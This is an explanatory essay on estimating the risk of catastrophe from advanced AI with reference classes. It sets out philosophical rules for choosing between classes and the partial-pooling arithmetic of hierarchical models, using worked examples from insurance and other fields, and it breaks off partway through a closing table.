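# Weighting broad and narrow reference classes when estimating risk from novel AI

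## The problem of estimating a risk with no track record

Reference class forecasting estimates the probability of an event from the record of similar cases. It works best where the record is long, as it is for car accidents or the sales of novels. It is much harder to apply to a catastrophe from an AI system more capable than any yet built, because no such system exists to observe and there is no failure rate to look up. Forecasters who want a number anyway borrow frequencies from past technologies, the arrival of humans among the other animals, or the AI systems already in use. Their estimates differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, one group of participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other put it at 0.12%.

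### Reference classes, from car insurance to AI

An insurer pricing a policy for a new driver faces a mild version of the same problem. The insurer cannot observe the driver's future accidents but can look at other drivers' records. Those drivers form a *reference class*, a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. The frequency of the outcome within that class is the *base rate*. If 500 of the 10,000 drivers in a city crashed last year, the base rate is 5%, which is a sensible first estimate for a new driver if the insurer knows only which city they live in.

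The insurer usually knows more about the new customer, such as the driver's age or the type of car, and can use these facts to refine the class. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, illustrates this with car insurance. Refinement produces *nested classes*, each inside the next: young drivers of sports cars in the city, all drivers in the city, all drivers in the country. The new customer belongs to all of these classes, which have different base rates. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that for car accidents, the choice of data might change the estimate by 20% or so, which an insurer can tolerate.

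A future AI system also belongs to several nested classes, so a forecaster can look at existing AI systems, at digital technologies in general (such as payment networks and operating systems), or at all technologies back to gunpowder and earlier. But the new driver is an ordinary member of the class of drivers, whereas the AI system in question is more capable than every AI system with a record. Although existing AI systems are the narrowest class, they may not be the closest match in capability, which is what makes people worry.

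Other classes do not fit in the chain. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad rather than specialised abilities). One is newly dominant species. Humans had abilities that other animals lacked, and a forecaster can ask what share of the other species died out after humans appeared. Another is large organisations, since a government or a corporation is in some sense more intelligent than any one person. These classes neither contain digital technologies nor fall within them, so a forecaster cannot rank all the candidates from narrow to broad and choose a point on that scale.

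The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with historical examples. Such examples can show that a kind of failure is possible, but they are not a reference class on their own. Estimating a base rate also requires counting the occasions when the same failure could have happened but did not.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimating risk from reference classes fails for human extinction from AI because the event has no reference class. They argue that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths provide no information about whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. But they also describe the difficulty as "a matter of degree, not kind". If relevance comes in degrees, a forecaster can discount a remote class instead of throwing it out. Whether the discounted class is still useful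 depends on how the forecaster calculates the discount, which most of the methods below address.

### The outside view and where it came from

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of information. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information describes the outcomes of similar cases, such as how novels sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scarce, and that neglecting distributional information is "perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction".

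Their main illustration was planning. A building goes up on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be high. With ten independent mishaps at 5% each, it is about 40%. Planners who think through the details tend to underestimate this combined chance. If they instead ask how long such projects usually take, they don't need to imagine each mishap, because the record already includes the delays from past ones.

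In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman traces the idea to a failure of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year he asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how comparable teams had fared. Fox realised that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He already had this information when he made his own estimate, yet that estimate was in line with everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

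A forecaster taking the *inside view* starts from the details of the case. For AI, those details are how developers train a system, what it can do and whether their safeguards would hold. A forecaster taking the *outside view* starts from what happened in similar cases and adjusts from there. Kahneman credits the terms to himself and Tversky, but Dan Lovallo, in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, recalls coining them with Kahneman in about 1993.

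The textbook story is weaker evidence than it looks. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy there "surely a fluke" and claims only that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies. Choosing a class was also unusually easy for the team, because Fox knew of several groups doing nearly the same job. Kahneman and Tversky recognised that many problems, such as predicting when someone would find a cure for leukaemia, are "essentially unique" and have little or no relevant record. In such cases, they wrote, the expert has only singular information to go on.

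An AI catastrophe looks like a problem of that type. But the 1977 report also gives a way to handle some cases that seem unique, which is to forecast a different quantity. The costs of development projects in different technologies can't be meaningfully compared, but their percentage overruns can, because overruns depend on how realistic planners are. Similarly, people who apply reference classes to AI ask how often a threatening invention, or a more capable newcomer, has led to disaster, rather than what the new machine will do.

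In a 2023 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman recommended looking at more than one reference class. If the base rates agree, the forecaster probably has it "more or less right", and if they conflict, the forecaster needs to think more. The base rates for AI conflict badly. Freitas-Groff found that the starting probability of human extinction from AGI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes.

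### Stable or relevant: the trade-off

Kahneman and Tversky used book sales to explain why the closest reference class may not be the best one. To predict the sales of a new title, a publisher might look at hardcover novels in general, books on the same topic or books by the same author. The widest class gives the best estimate of how sales vary, but its members may be too mixed for a meaningful comparison. The author's own books are the natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new one could easily sell more or fewer copies than any before it. Kahneman and Tversky thought that books on the same topic, the class of middle breadth, might be the best choice in this example.

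Another option is to use both the narrow class and the wide one, giving each a weight. In the earlier example of a city with 10,000 drivers and 500 crashes, 20 of the drivers might be young people with a particular sports car, 3 of whom crashed. Another young driver with the same car then asks for an insurance quote.

*No pooling* estimates each class from its own data alone, which here gives 3 in 20, or 15%. *Complete pooling* treats all cases as one class with a single rate, which gives 5%. *Partial pooling* takes a weighted average of the two rates. If the narrow class gets an illustrative weight of 30%, the estimate is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 5% = 8%. In practice, a statistical model sets the weight based on how much data the narrow class has and how much such classes differ from one another.

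Now suppose that one of the three young drivers had braked in time.

| Method | Estimate with 3 crashes in 20 | Estimate with 2 crashes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 15% | 10% |
| Partial pooling (30% weight on the narrow class) | 8% | 6.5% |
| Complete pooling | 5% | 4.99% |

Whether one driver avoids a crash changes the unpooled estimate by five percentage points but barely changes the completely pooled one. That stability is useful only if young sports-car drivers crash about as often as everyone else. If their true rate is 15%, the completely pooled estimate is stable but wrong by a factor of three.

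Both extremes make an assumption about how much the true rates vary across a population. According to the documentation of Stan, a programming language for statistical models, complete pooling assumes zero variance, so every class has the same rate, while no pooling assumes infinite variance, so the rate in one class carries no information about the rate in another. Few people would defend either assumption about drivers or technologies.

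The trade-off is much starker with AI. The class of all technologies is so large that one more case hardly changes any base rate, but it includes inventions such as the bicycle and the zip fastener, which had no potential to threaten human survival. The most advanced AI systems of the past few years are far closer to the case at hand, but there are so few of them that a single serious accident would change the base rate drastically.

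Kahneman and Tversky proposed similar arithmetic for correcting intuitive predictions. For example, an editor might expect a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies when books in its category average 4,000. The editor believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which gives a rough index of predictability of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected estimate moves that fraction of the way from the average to his guess, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. An editor with no ability to tell good sellers from bad should predict 4,000 every time. Publishers can estimate the right fraction from their past guesses, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no scored guesses about such events to use.

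### Which outcome, and per what?

"AI risk" covers outcomes with very different probabilities. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts how likely two of them were by the end of 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median forecast for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, which makes the first outcome at least twelve times as likely as the second.

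Risk estimates should distinguish three outcomes. *Extinction* is the death of all humans. A *lesser catastrophe* is mass death or destruction short of that, and it needs a stated threshold. *Loss of control* is harder to define. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed existing definitions and found no consensus, even on whether people could regain control afterwards. They propose three degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction.

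The top degree on that scale overlaps with extinction, and the bottom one may not be a catastrophe. To keep the outcomes distinct, it is simpler to use "loss of control" only for AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, whether or not people die as a result.

The distinctions matter because a reference class may provide evidence about one outcome and none about another. Freitas-Groff looked for evidence on extinction and takeover. He defines takeover as the share of resources otherwise available to humans that AI would come to control.

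| Reference class | Evidence on extinction | Evidence on takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that died out | Share of land and of animal biomass under human control |
| Large organisations | None | Share of spending, jobs and assets |
| Earlier inventions | No human extinction so far | Share of major inventions that transformed society |
| Existing AI systems | Extrapolation from recorded incidents | Extrapolation from the share of work that AI could automate |

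The takeover column mixes different kinds of quantity. Freitas-Groff's 20% average for large organisations is a share of resources, while his average of about 14% for earlier inventions over fifty years is the probability that an invention proves transformative. He acknowledges the mismatch, but anyone who averages the column still combines unlike quantities.

Reference classes can also give rates in different units, which makes them hard to compare. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* covers events that killed 1% of the world's population within a decade, which naturally gives a rate per year or per century. A class of inventions gives a rate per invention. A constant risk of 0.1% per year compounds to about 4.9% over fifty years, but converting a risk of 0.1% per invention into a fifty-year risk also requires an estimate of how many inventions to expect in that time.

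The choice of unit can reverse which of two risks looks larger. For known extinction threats such as asteroids and supernovae, Freitas-Groff's average probability of human extinction is about 0.005% over fifty years and 0.12% per occurrence. The second figure is some 23 times higher because it assumes that one of these rare events has happened. For existing AI systems, where he calls the extrapolation tenuous, the average is 0.07% over fifty years and roughly one in a million per invention. Here the second figure is hundreds of times lower because the total risk is divided among a great many inventions.

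"Risk" therefore has to mean the probability of one named outcome, either within a stated period or given that someone builds the system. For an AI more capable than any yet built, the question is how likely the outcome is if someone builds it. A forecast of catastrophe from such a system by 2070 also depends on whether anyone builds it in time. A forecaster who puts the conditional risk at 10%, and the chance that the system arrives early enough to do its damage by 2070 at 50%, should report a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070.

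## Rules that choose a single reference class

A *direct inference* sets the probability of an outcome in a single case equal to its frequency in a class the case belongs to. For example, an insurer might give a new driver a 5% chance of crashing because 5% of the city's drivers crash. A case can belong to several classes with different frequencies, and philosophers call the question of which one to use the *reference class problem*. Most of the rules they have proposed pick one class and ignore the others, which works poorly when the most relevant class has the least data.

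### Classes too wide and too narrow

Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, gives the example of Roland, a male Austrian. If 27.3% of male Austrians smoke, the probability that Roland smokes is 0.273. If Roland is also 32, and 35.7% of male Austrians of that age smoke, 0.357 replaces 0.273 as the probability. Choosing a class is harder when we know only that between 20% and 50% of the 32-year-olds smoke. Their class is still more relevant to Roland, but the figure for all male Austrians is far more precise.

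Venn discussed the same difficulty in the nineteenth century in *The Logic of Chance*, using the example of estimating how long John Smith will live. The class of all Englishmen is too wide, because Smith also comes from a particular part of England, lives in a particular province abroad, and so on without end, and many of these facts affect his chances. But each added fact shrinks the class, and Venn thought that statistics deals only with averages of large numbers. He rejected very narrow classes for "a practical rather than a theoretical reason". If the class contains only John Smith, its death rate for next year is either 0 or 1, and nobody can know which in advance.

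Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, turned this compromise into a rule that forecasters should use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The rule's weakness is that the estimate can change sharply depending on what counts as reliable. In the earlier insurance example, 3 of the city's 20 young sports-car drivers crashed. If 20 drivers are enough for reliable statistics, the new customer's risk is 15%, and if they aren't, it is 5%. The rule allows no estimate in between. It can also leave a forecaster with a class too wide to be useful, which Wallmann says often happens in personalised medicine.

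Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects every interpretation of probability that is informative enough to guide anyone, not just frequentism, which defines probability as frequency. Some philosophers define probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, but a single car journey is an instance of many kinds of set-up. Others define it as the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion, and they have to say which evidence counts. Subjectivists define it as a person's degree of belief. Those who ask only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other avoid the problem, but they have no objection to an insurer who gives every driver a 95% chance of crashing. If they add that beliefs should follow the known frequencies, they have to choose which frequencies to use.

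Hájek responds by treating all probabilities as conditional. There is one probability of crashing given that the driver is young and another given the type of car, but no single correct probability of crashing beyond these. This removes a puzzle about what probabilities are, but the insurer still has to decide which conditional probability to base the premium on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) follows Hájek in arguing that the problem remains even if probabilities for individuals are only degrees of belief. A forecaster who describes a 20% risk of AI catastrophe as a personal degree of belief still needs a view on which records, if any, should have shaped it.

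### Precision against specificity

Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng tried to avoid a cut-off for reliability. Their rules, as Wallmann describes them, represent what is known about each class as a range. Two ranges conflict if neither lies wholly inside the other.

Under the *criterion of specificity*, the forecaster uses the narrower class if the ranges conflict. For example, if the broad class gives 40–60% and the narrow one 50–80%, the forecaster uses 50–80%. If the ranges don't conflict, the forecaster follows the *criterion of precision* and uses the tighter one, so 30–50% for the broad class is chosen over 25–70% for the narrow one. Precision applies to Roland's case because 27.3% lies between 20% and 50%, so his probability of smoking stays at 27.3%. The idea, which is sensible enough, is that vague information about a narrow class shouldn't displace precise information about a broad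 one unless the two conflict.

A small change in the data can change the answer a lot. Suppose the rate in the narrow class is anywhere from 20% to 60%, and the rate in the broad class is exactly 20%. The broad rate is within the narrow range, so the answer is 20%. If the broad rate drops to 19%, it conflicts with the narrow range. The answer then comes from the more specific class and becomes 20–60%, which raises the top of the estimate by 40 percentage points.

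With more classes, the answer becomes even more sensitive to small changes in the ranges. Another of Wallmann's examples has five nested classes with ranges, from the narrowest class to the broadest, of 20–80%, 19–60%, 40–80%, 20–30% and 21–22%. Kyburg and Teng work outwards from the narrowest class, discard every range that conflicts with a narrower class's range still in play, and then take the tightest range left, which is 40–80%. If the second range started at 20% instead of 19%, it would survive and eliminate 40–80%, and the answer would be 21–22%.

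The criterion of precision also treats every value in a range as equally good. If the range of 20–60% comes from a sample, the rate in that sample was probably close to 40%. The sample is therefore evidence against a rate of 20%, but a forecaster who follows the criterion would still adopt 20% if that were the broad rate.

Stone's 1987 example shows how this can lead to a bad bet. The Ace Urn Company fills urns with balls, 51% of which are red. In urns from its Taiwan division, the share of red balls is between 1% and 52%. Someone draws a ball from a Taiwanese urn and offers a good meal to anyone who guesses its colour or rolls a six with a fair die. Since 51% lies inside the range for Taiwan, the criterion of precision puts the probability of red at 51% and recommends guessing red, which is a worse bet than the die if the true share is close to 1%. Stone and Wallmann would guess black, because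 nearly all of the range lies below 50%.

Black is the better guess unless the company's divisions all order nearly the same mix. So the right answer depends on how much the divisions differ, which Kyburg and Teng's criteria don't take into account.

### When the narrowest class is provably best

Nearly everyone in this debate prefers the narrower class when both rates are known. In *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, Thorn noted that hardly anyone had argued for this preference, and proved a theorem that supports it.

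The theorem concerns *proper scoring rules*. These are ways of scoring forecasts under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they actually believe. The best-known one penalises a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, counting a crash as 1 and no crash as 0. Suppose that exactly 15% of a group of drivers will crash, and that a forecaster who can't tell them apart gives each the same probability *p*. The average penalty is then

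(*p* − 0.15)² + 0.1275.

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when *p* is 15%. A forecaster who uses the city's 5% instead gets an average penalty of 0.1375. Thorn shows that under every proper scoring rule, the known rate in the narrowest class the forecaster can identify is at least as accurate as any other number.

The theorem depends on several conditions. The forecaster must give the same probability to cases that look identical, which rules out lucky guesses about individuals. The scoring rule must also be proper. Under an improper rule, such as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the best forecast for the group would be 0%, since most of its members won't crash. Finally, the theorem concerns total accuracy over the whole class, so it doesn't guarantee a more accurate forecast for each member. For a driver who gets through the year safely,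 5% was a more accurate forecast than 15%.

Philosophers disagree about whether that last condition matters for a one-off event. John Pollock, who also worked on direct inference, thought it didn't, because "all cases are single cases" and a policy that does well in general will tend to do well in each. Jon Williamson prefers to limit the worst-case loss. If a sample suggests a rate of 25%, with a plausible range of 10–40%, Williamson's rule picks the value in the range closest to one half, which is 40%. For a rare catastrophe, the rule would always pick the top of the range. Pollock's argument is persuasive for insurers, who make thousands of forecasts, but less so for human extinction, because no one would survive to average that outcome with others.

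The larger limitation is that the forecaster has to know the rate in the narrow class. The insurer knows that 3 of 20 young sports-car drivers crashed last year, but not how often such drivers crash in general. Thorn therefore extends the theorem to *expected* frequencies. The forecaster lists the possible rates for the narrow class, gives each a probability, and takes the weighted average. This average gives the best expected accuracy, provided the probabilities are sound.

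The forecaster now always chooses the narrowest class and uses the broad class's record to help estimate the narrow class's rate.

### How much do subclasses vary?

Thorn counts subsets to get probabilities for the possible rates. In one example, Company B has 100 soldiers, of whom 25 are non-commissioned officers (NCOs). Bill belongs to its ten-member command unit, in which either 20% or 30% are NCOs. Thorn considers every group of ten soldiers from the company that has either two or three NCOs. About 52.6% of these groups have two and 47.4% have three. The probability that Bill is an NCO is the expected share of NCOs in his unit, which is 0.526 × 20% + 0.474 × 30%, or about 24.7%.

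Wallmann objects that this method moves the estimate much too far towards the broad rate. If the share of NCOs in the command unit is either 20% or 70%, Thorn's method gives 20.3%, because groups of ten with two NCOs outnumber groups of ten with seven by about 156 to 1. The method therefore gives the 70% possibility almost no weight, whatever the reason for taking it seriously.

The cause is that arbitrary subsets of a large class are nearly all alike. If a class has *N* members and a rate of *r*, the rates in its subsets of size *n* have a standard deviation of

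√[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)].

If the overall rate is 25%, the standard deviation of the rate across randomly drawn groups is 13 percentage points for groups of 10 out of 100, 4 points for groups of 100 out of 1,000, and 0.4 points for groups of 10,000 out of a million. Real subclasses can differ much more than random groups of the same size. Smoking rates in the United States vary strongly with age, gender, education and poverty, although each group being compared contains millions of people.

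Wallmann's explanation is that people don't pick reference classes at random. They pick young drivers or poor households because they think youth or poverty affects the outcome, and they are often right. Armies likewise choose the members of a command unit partly by rank, so the unit isn't a random sample of soldiers.

Thorn, in *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, accepts part of the criticism. If the rate in a class of 10,000 is 80%, and a sample from a subclass of 1,000 puts the subclass's rate between 45% and 55%, counting subsets gives 54.97%, almost the top of the range. Thorn agrees that this is implausible, though he defends it if the range comes from a complete count instead of a sample. His revised method gives a sample more weight as it grows. If 20% of Bavarian voters chose the Social Democrats, but 40% of a sample of 100 Nuremberg voters did, the revised estimate for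 Nuremberg is between 35.7% and 39.4%. With a sample of 1,000, it is between 38.6% and 39.9%. This is an improvement, although the method still counts arbitrary subsets to decide between the rates that the sample leaves open.

### From choosing a class to weighting classes

Wallmann's remedy is to replace arbitrary subsets with the subclasses that people use. He calls the spread of rates among them the *natural distribution*. The forecaster uses this distribution as a prior, which is the set of probabilities given to the possible rates before looking at data from the narrow class. The forecaster then multiplies each rate's prior probability by the probability of the observed data if that rate were true, and rescales the results to sum to one. The final estimate is the average of the possible rates, weighted by these updated probabilities.

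The insurance example can show what difference the prior makes. Suppose the subclasses insurers use vary widely, with a crash rate of 2% in 60% of them, 4% in another 20%, and 15% in the remaining 20%. Now suppose instead that they are nearly alike, with equal numbers at 4%, 5% and 6%. Both sets of invented figures average 5%, the rate for the whole city.

| Data on young sports-car drivers | Estimate if subclasses vary widely | Estimate if subclasses are nearly alike |
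|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 3 crashes among 20 drivers | 12.8% | 5.3% |
| 30 crashes among 200 drivers | 15.0% | 6.0% |

The middle row uses the same 20 drivers in both columns, but one estimate is more than twice the other. The 12.8% estimate is a weighted average, with 78% of the weight on the narrow class's own 15% and 22% on the city's 5%. When the subclasses are nearly alike, the narrow class gets only 3% of the weight. The bottom right cell shows why Wallmann thinks a prior with too little spread is dangerous. Even 200 drivers with a crash rate of 15% don't raise the estimate above 6%, because the prior ruled out anything higher.

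Like partial pooling, this method weights the classes instead of choosing between them. It also avoids the sudden jumps in the estimate that troubled Kyburg and Teng, because a small change in the broad rate changes the estimate only slightly.

Wallmann leaves measuring the natural distribution to further research. He suggests collecting a sample of direct inferences that people have drawn and checking how far the rates in their subclasses were from the rates in the wider classes. Alternatively, one can assume some of the distribution's properties, such as that the subclass rates average out to the broad rate. Hierarchical models, which statisticians developed separately, estimate the spread of the rates from the data on the classes themselves.

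### Classes that overlap

The rules so far apply only when one class contains the other, which is not true of newly dominant species and earlier inventions. If a superhuman AI belongs to both classes, it is the only member they share, so there are no other cases to count.

When two reference classes overlap, Reichenbach advised using the class of cases that belong to both. For example, the life expectancy of a 21-year-old with tuberculosis should be estimated from statistics on 21-year-olds with tuberculosis. If there are none, he thought no inference was possible and the only remedy was to collect some. Kyburg and Teng's combination rule is more permissive. It takes the smallest range that covers the estimates for both classes, so rates of 40% and 70% give 40–70%. This is cautious, but when the estimates differ as much as they do for AI, the range may be too wide to help with any decision.

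Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, proposes a way to get a single number. Robert lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor of a building. Of the residents with south-facing flats, 60% own a car, and of those on the third floor, 40% do. Thorn pairs every south-facing resident with every third-floor resident, and keeps only the pairs in which both people own a car or neither does. Robert paired with himself is one of these. If the rates in the two classes are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the share of car owners among the remaining pairs is

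*r*₁*r*₂ / [*r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)].

This gives 50% for Robert. The set of pairs counts as more specific than either original class, so Thorn thinks anyone who prefers specific classes should accept the result.

The construction's result depends on how the groups are formed. A referee pointed out to Thorn that one can also form groups of three by using one of the classes twice. With rates of 75% and 25%, pairs give 50%, but groups of three that use the 25% class twice give 25%. Thorn avoids this by limiting the size of the groups, but admits that he knows of no direct and compelling argument for a limit.

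Pollock had proposed a formula that also uses the background rate of the outcome among all objects. It gives the same answer as treating membership in each class as an independent piece of evidence. The table compares the three approaches, using an illustrative background rate of 1% for Pollock's formula.

| Rates in the two classes | Kyburg and Teng | Thorn | Pollock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 40–60% | 50% | 99% |
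| 60% and 70% | 60–70% | 78% | 99.7% |
| 10% and 10% | 10% | 1.2% | 55% |

The bottom row is the one that matters for catastrophes. Thorn's formula treats 50% as neutral, so any lower rate counts as evidence against disaster, and two classes in which a tenth of cases end in disaster combine to give a risk of about 1%. That must be too low if disasters are normally much rarer than one in ten, because membership of either class should then raise the estimate. Pollock's formula, which uses the background rate among all objects, handles this better. Thorn objects that this rate is usually extreme (gun owners, for example, are a tiny share of all objects), which leads the formula to peculiar conclusions. A forecaster could instead use the rate in a sensible wider class, but the assumption of independence would still be a problem for AI. People compare AI to both newly dominant species and large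 organisations because of their superior abilities, so the formula would count that similarity twice.

Before using any formula, it helps to check whether the answer already follows from the data. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) uses the example of a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom paid, to illustrate how different classes support different answers about whether a spectator named Alfred paid. Ten spectators are former Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three are Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. But because only 10 people paid in total, the 9 scouts and 2 Canadians who paid must include someone who is in both groups. Only Alfred is in both, so he must have paid.

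### Repeated forecasts

Roth and Tolbert mainly argue that the reference class problem shrinks when someone makes many forecasts of the same kind. A hospital might have two statistical models that predict which patients will be readmitted. Both could match the observed readmission rate in every class anyone has checked, such as men, smokers and the over-70s, and still disagree about many individual patients.

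In that situation, the hospital can use the disagreement to define a new reference class. It takes the patients for whom the first model's prediction is much higher than the second's, or those for whom it is much lower, whichever group is larger. The two models' average predictions for this group are far apart, so at least one must be far from the group's actual readmission rate. The hospital corrects that model, which reduces its squared error, and then looks for the next disagreement. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end, and by then the two models give similar predictions for nearly every patient.

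The method needs a large but practical amount of data. Roth and Tolbert say it takes about 34,000 cases to bring two fairly good models within five percentage points of each other for 95% of patients. They state that the method doesn't help with a single forecast. It could help predict everyday failures of AI systems, which happen often enough to count, but it can't settle a disagreement about an AI catastrophe because there is no group of past cases to show whose forecast was closer.

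### When the narrow class has no data

For AI systems more capable than any yet built, the narrowest class is empty. Reichenbach would use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, and Venn's preference for large numbers also favours a broader class. For Kyburg and Teng, the rate in an empty class could be anything from 0% to 100%. No other estimate conflicts with a range that wide, so their criterion of precision selects the broad rate.

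Thorn reaches the same answer by counting. If nobody knows anything about the command unit of Company B, its share of NCOs could be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. These values average exactly 25%, the rate for the whole company, when each is weighted by the number of possible groups with that share. Wallmann agrees with the answer but attributes it to "a lucky coincidence", because he thinks Thorn averages over the wrong subsets. His own method also gives the broad rate if the subclasses people use average to it.

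With no data on the narrow class, these rules all give the broad rate as the best single number, but they differ in how firmly a forecaster should hold it. A forecaster who follows Kyburg and Teng reports the broad rate as if it were the rate for advanced AI. One who follows Wallmann reports the same number as the average of a wide spread of possible rates, and should expect to revise it sharply once there is any experience with such systems. In the earlier table, where subclasses vary widely, 20 cases moved the estimate from 5% to 12.8%.

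The agreement also depends on everyone starting from the same broad class. Existing AI systems, digital technologies and all technologies each contain many cases, and which one Reichenbach's rule selects depends on how strictly a forecaster reads "reliable". A forecaster can even construct a class to produce a chosen answer. Thorn gives the example of a class containing the 25 NCOs in Company B and one other soldier, Bob. At least 96% of its members are NCOs, but that figure is no evidence about whether Bob is one. Adding advanced AI to a list of past disasters would rig the class in the same way. Thorn excludes such gerrymandered classes, but with real technologies it is often hard to tell a reasonable grouping from a gerrymandered one.

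Every direct inference also assumes that the new case is as likely to have the outcome as a randomly chosen member of the class. Thorn calls it an open problem exactly when that assumption is reasonable. The assumption is doubtful for advanced AI, which people single out from other technologies because they suspect it is more dangerous. If such suspicions are right more often than not, the classes people single out will have higher rates on average than the broad class, and the broad rate will be too low a starting point. If people tend to be alarmed by whatever is new, the broad rate may be about right. The record of past alarms about technology would help decide between these two possibilities, but none of the rules uses it.

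## How partial pooling weights nested classes

A *hierarchical model* places cases inside classes and classes inside a wider class, and gives each layer its own amount of variation. These amounts determine the weights for partial pooling. The between-class spread matters most, and Wallmann left it to further research. When only a few classes have a record, the data barely determine this spread, so the forecaster's assumption about it can change the final estimate severalfold.

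### Three layers of variation

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the risk that a new AI system will cause a serious accident in a year of use. In this invented example, the typical rate is 1% a year for technologies in general and 10% a year for the four existing AI systems that have records.

The model converts each of these percentages to *log-odds* before averaging them, using ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] for a probability *p*. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.20 and 1% has −4.60. Unlike probabilities, log-odds can take any value, so they suit the normal distributions in the model. For small risks, equal ratios between probabilities also produce nearly equal differences in log-odds. The difference is 2.31 between 0.1% and 1%, and 2.40 between 1% and 10%.

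The model has three layers, each with its own standard deviation.

| Layer | What varies | Standard deviation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | The average of each class, around the broad mean μ | ω, the between-class spread | 1.5 or 0.3 |
| Members | The true log-odds of each system, around its class average | τ | 1 |
| Measurement | The measured log-odds of each system, around the true value | *s* | 1 |

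For a system with *x* accidents in *N* years, the measurement error *s* is roughly √[1/*x* + 1/(*N* − *x*)], so one accident in ten years gives an error of about 1.05. The formula is undefined when *x* is zero, and classes without accidents need a different model.

Röver, Rindskopf and Friede (2023), in *How trace plots help interpret meta-analysis results*, justify the model's normal distribution for measurement error when samples are large, but call its normal distribution of true values mostly a convenient choice. The model also assumes that the true rates are unrelated to how precisely anyone has measured them. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, point out that this assumption fails if better schools attract more pupils and so have more precise estimates. Among technologies, the most dangerous could have the least precise estimates, because people may abandon them early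 and leave only a short record.

### Deriving the weight

One of the forecaster's two pieces of evidence about the average for AI systems is the broad mean. Class averages vary around it with variance ω², so it's a good guide when ω is small.

The other estimate is the measured average of the *n* AI systems with records. It can differ from the true class average because these systems happen to be atypical, which contributes a variance of τ²/*n*, or because their records are noisy, which contributes *s*²/*n*. The total variance is (τ² + *s*²)/*n*.

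Bayes' theorem combines two normally distributed pieces of evidence by weighting each in proportion to one divided by its variance. The weight on the narrow class is therefore

*w* = [*n*/(τ² + *s*²)] / [*n*/(τ² + *s*²) + 1/ω²].

Multiplying the top and bottom by ω²(τ² + *s*²)/*n* gives the simpler form

*w* = ω² / [ω² + (τ² + *s*²)/*n*].

The broad mean gets the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. Morris (1983) derives the same result in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference* and calls the broad mean's weight a "shrinking coefficient".

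The weight on the narrow class is zero when ω is zero (complete pooling) and approaches one as ω grows without limit (no pooling). It rises with the number of systems in the class and falls when those systems vary more or their records are noisier.

In the example, (τ² + *s*²)/*n* is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If ω is 1.5, the weight on the AI systems is 2.25/2.75 = 0.82. The estimated class average in log-odds is

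−4.60 + 0.82 × 2.40 = −2.63,

which converts back to 6.7%. If ω is 0.3, the weight is 0.09/0.59 = 0.15, and the estimate is 1.4%. The four systems and their records are the same in both calculations.

Averaging the percentages with the same weights would have given 8.4% and 2.4%, so the choice of scale also affects the estimate. Averaging log-odds gives a result closer to the smaller risk.

Another way to write the formula is *w* = *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *k* = (τ² + *s*²)/ω². The broad mean then counts for as much as *k* members of the narrow class, which is 0.9 AI systems if ω is 1.5 and 22 if ω is 0.3. Calculating *k* helps check whether an assumed spread is sensible, since most people find it easier to say how many AI systems the record of other technologies should count for than to name a standard deviation in log-odds.

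| AI systems with records | ω = 1.5: weight | ω = 1.5: estimate | ω = 0.3: weight | ω = 0.3: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 3.5% | 0.04 | 1.1% |
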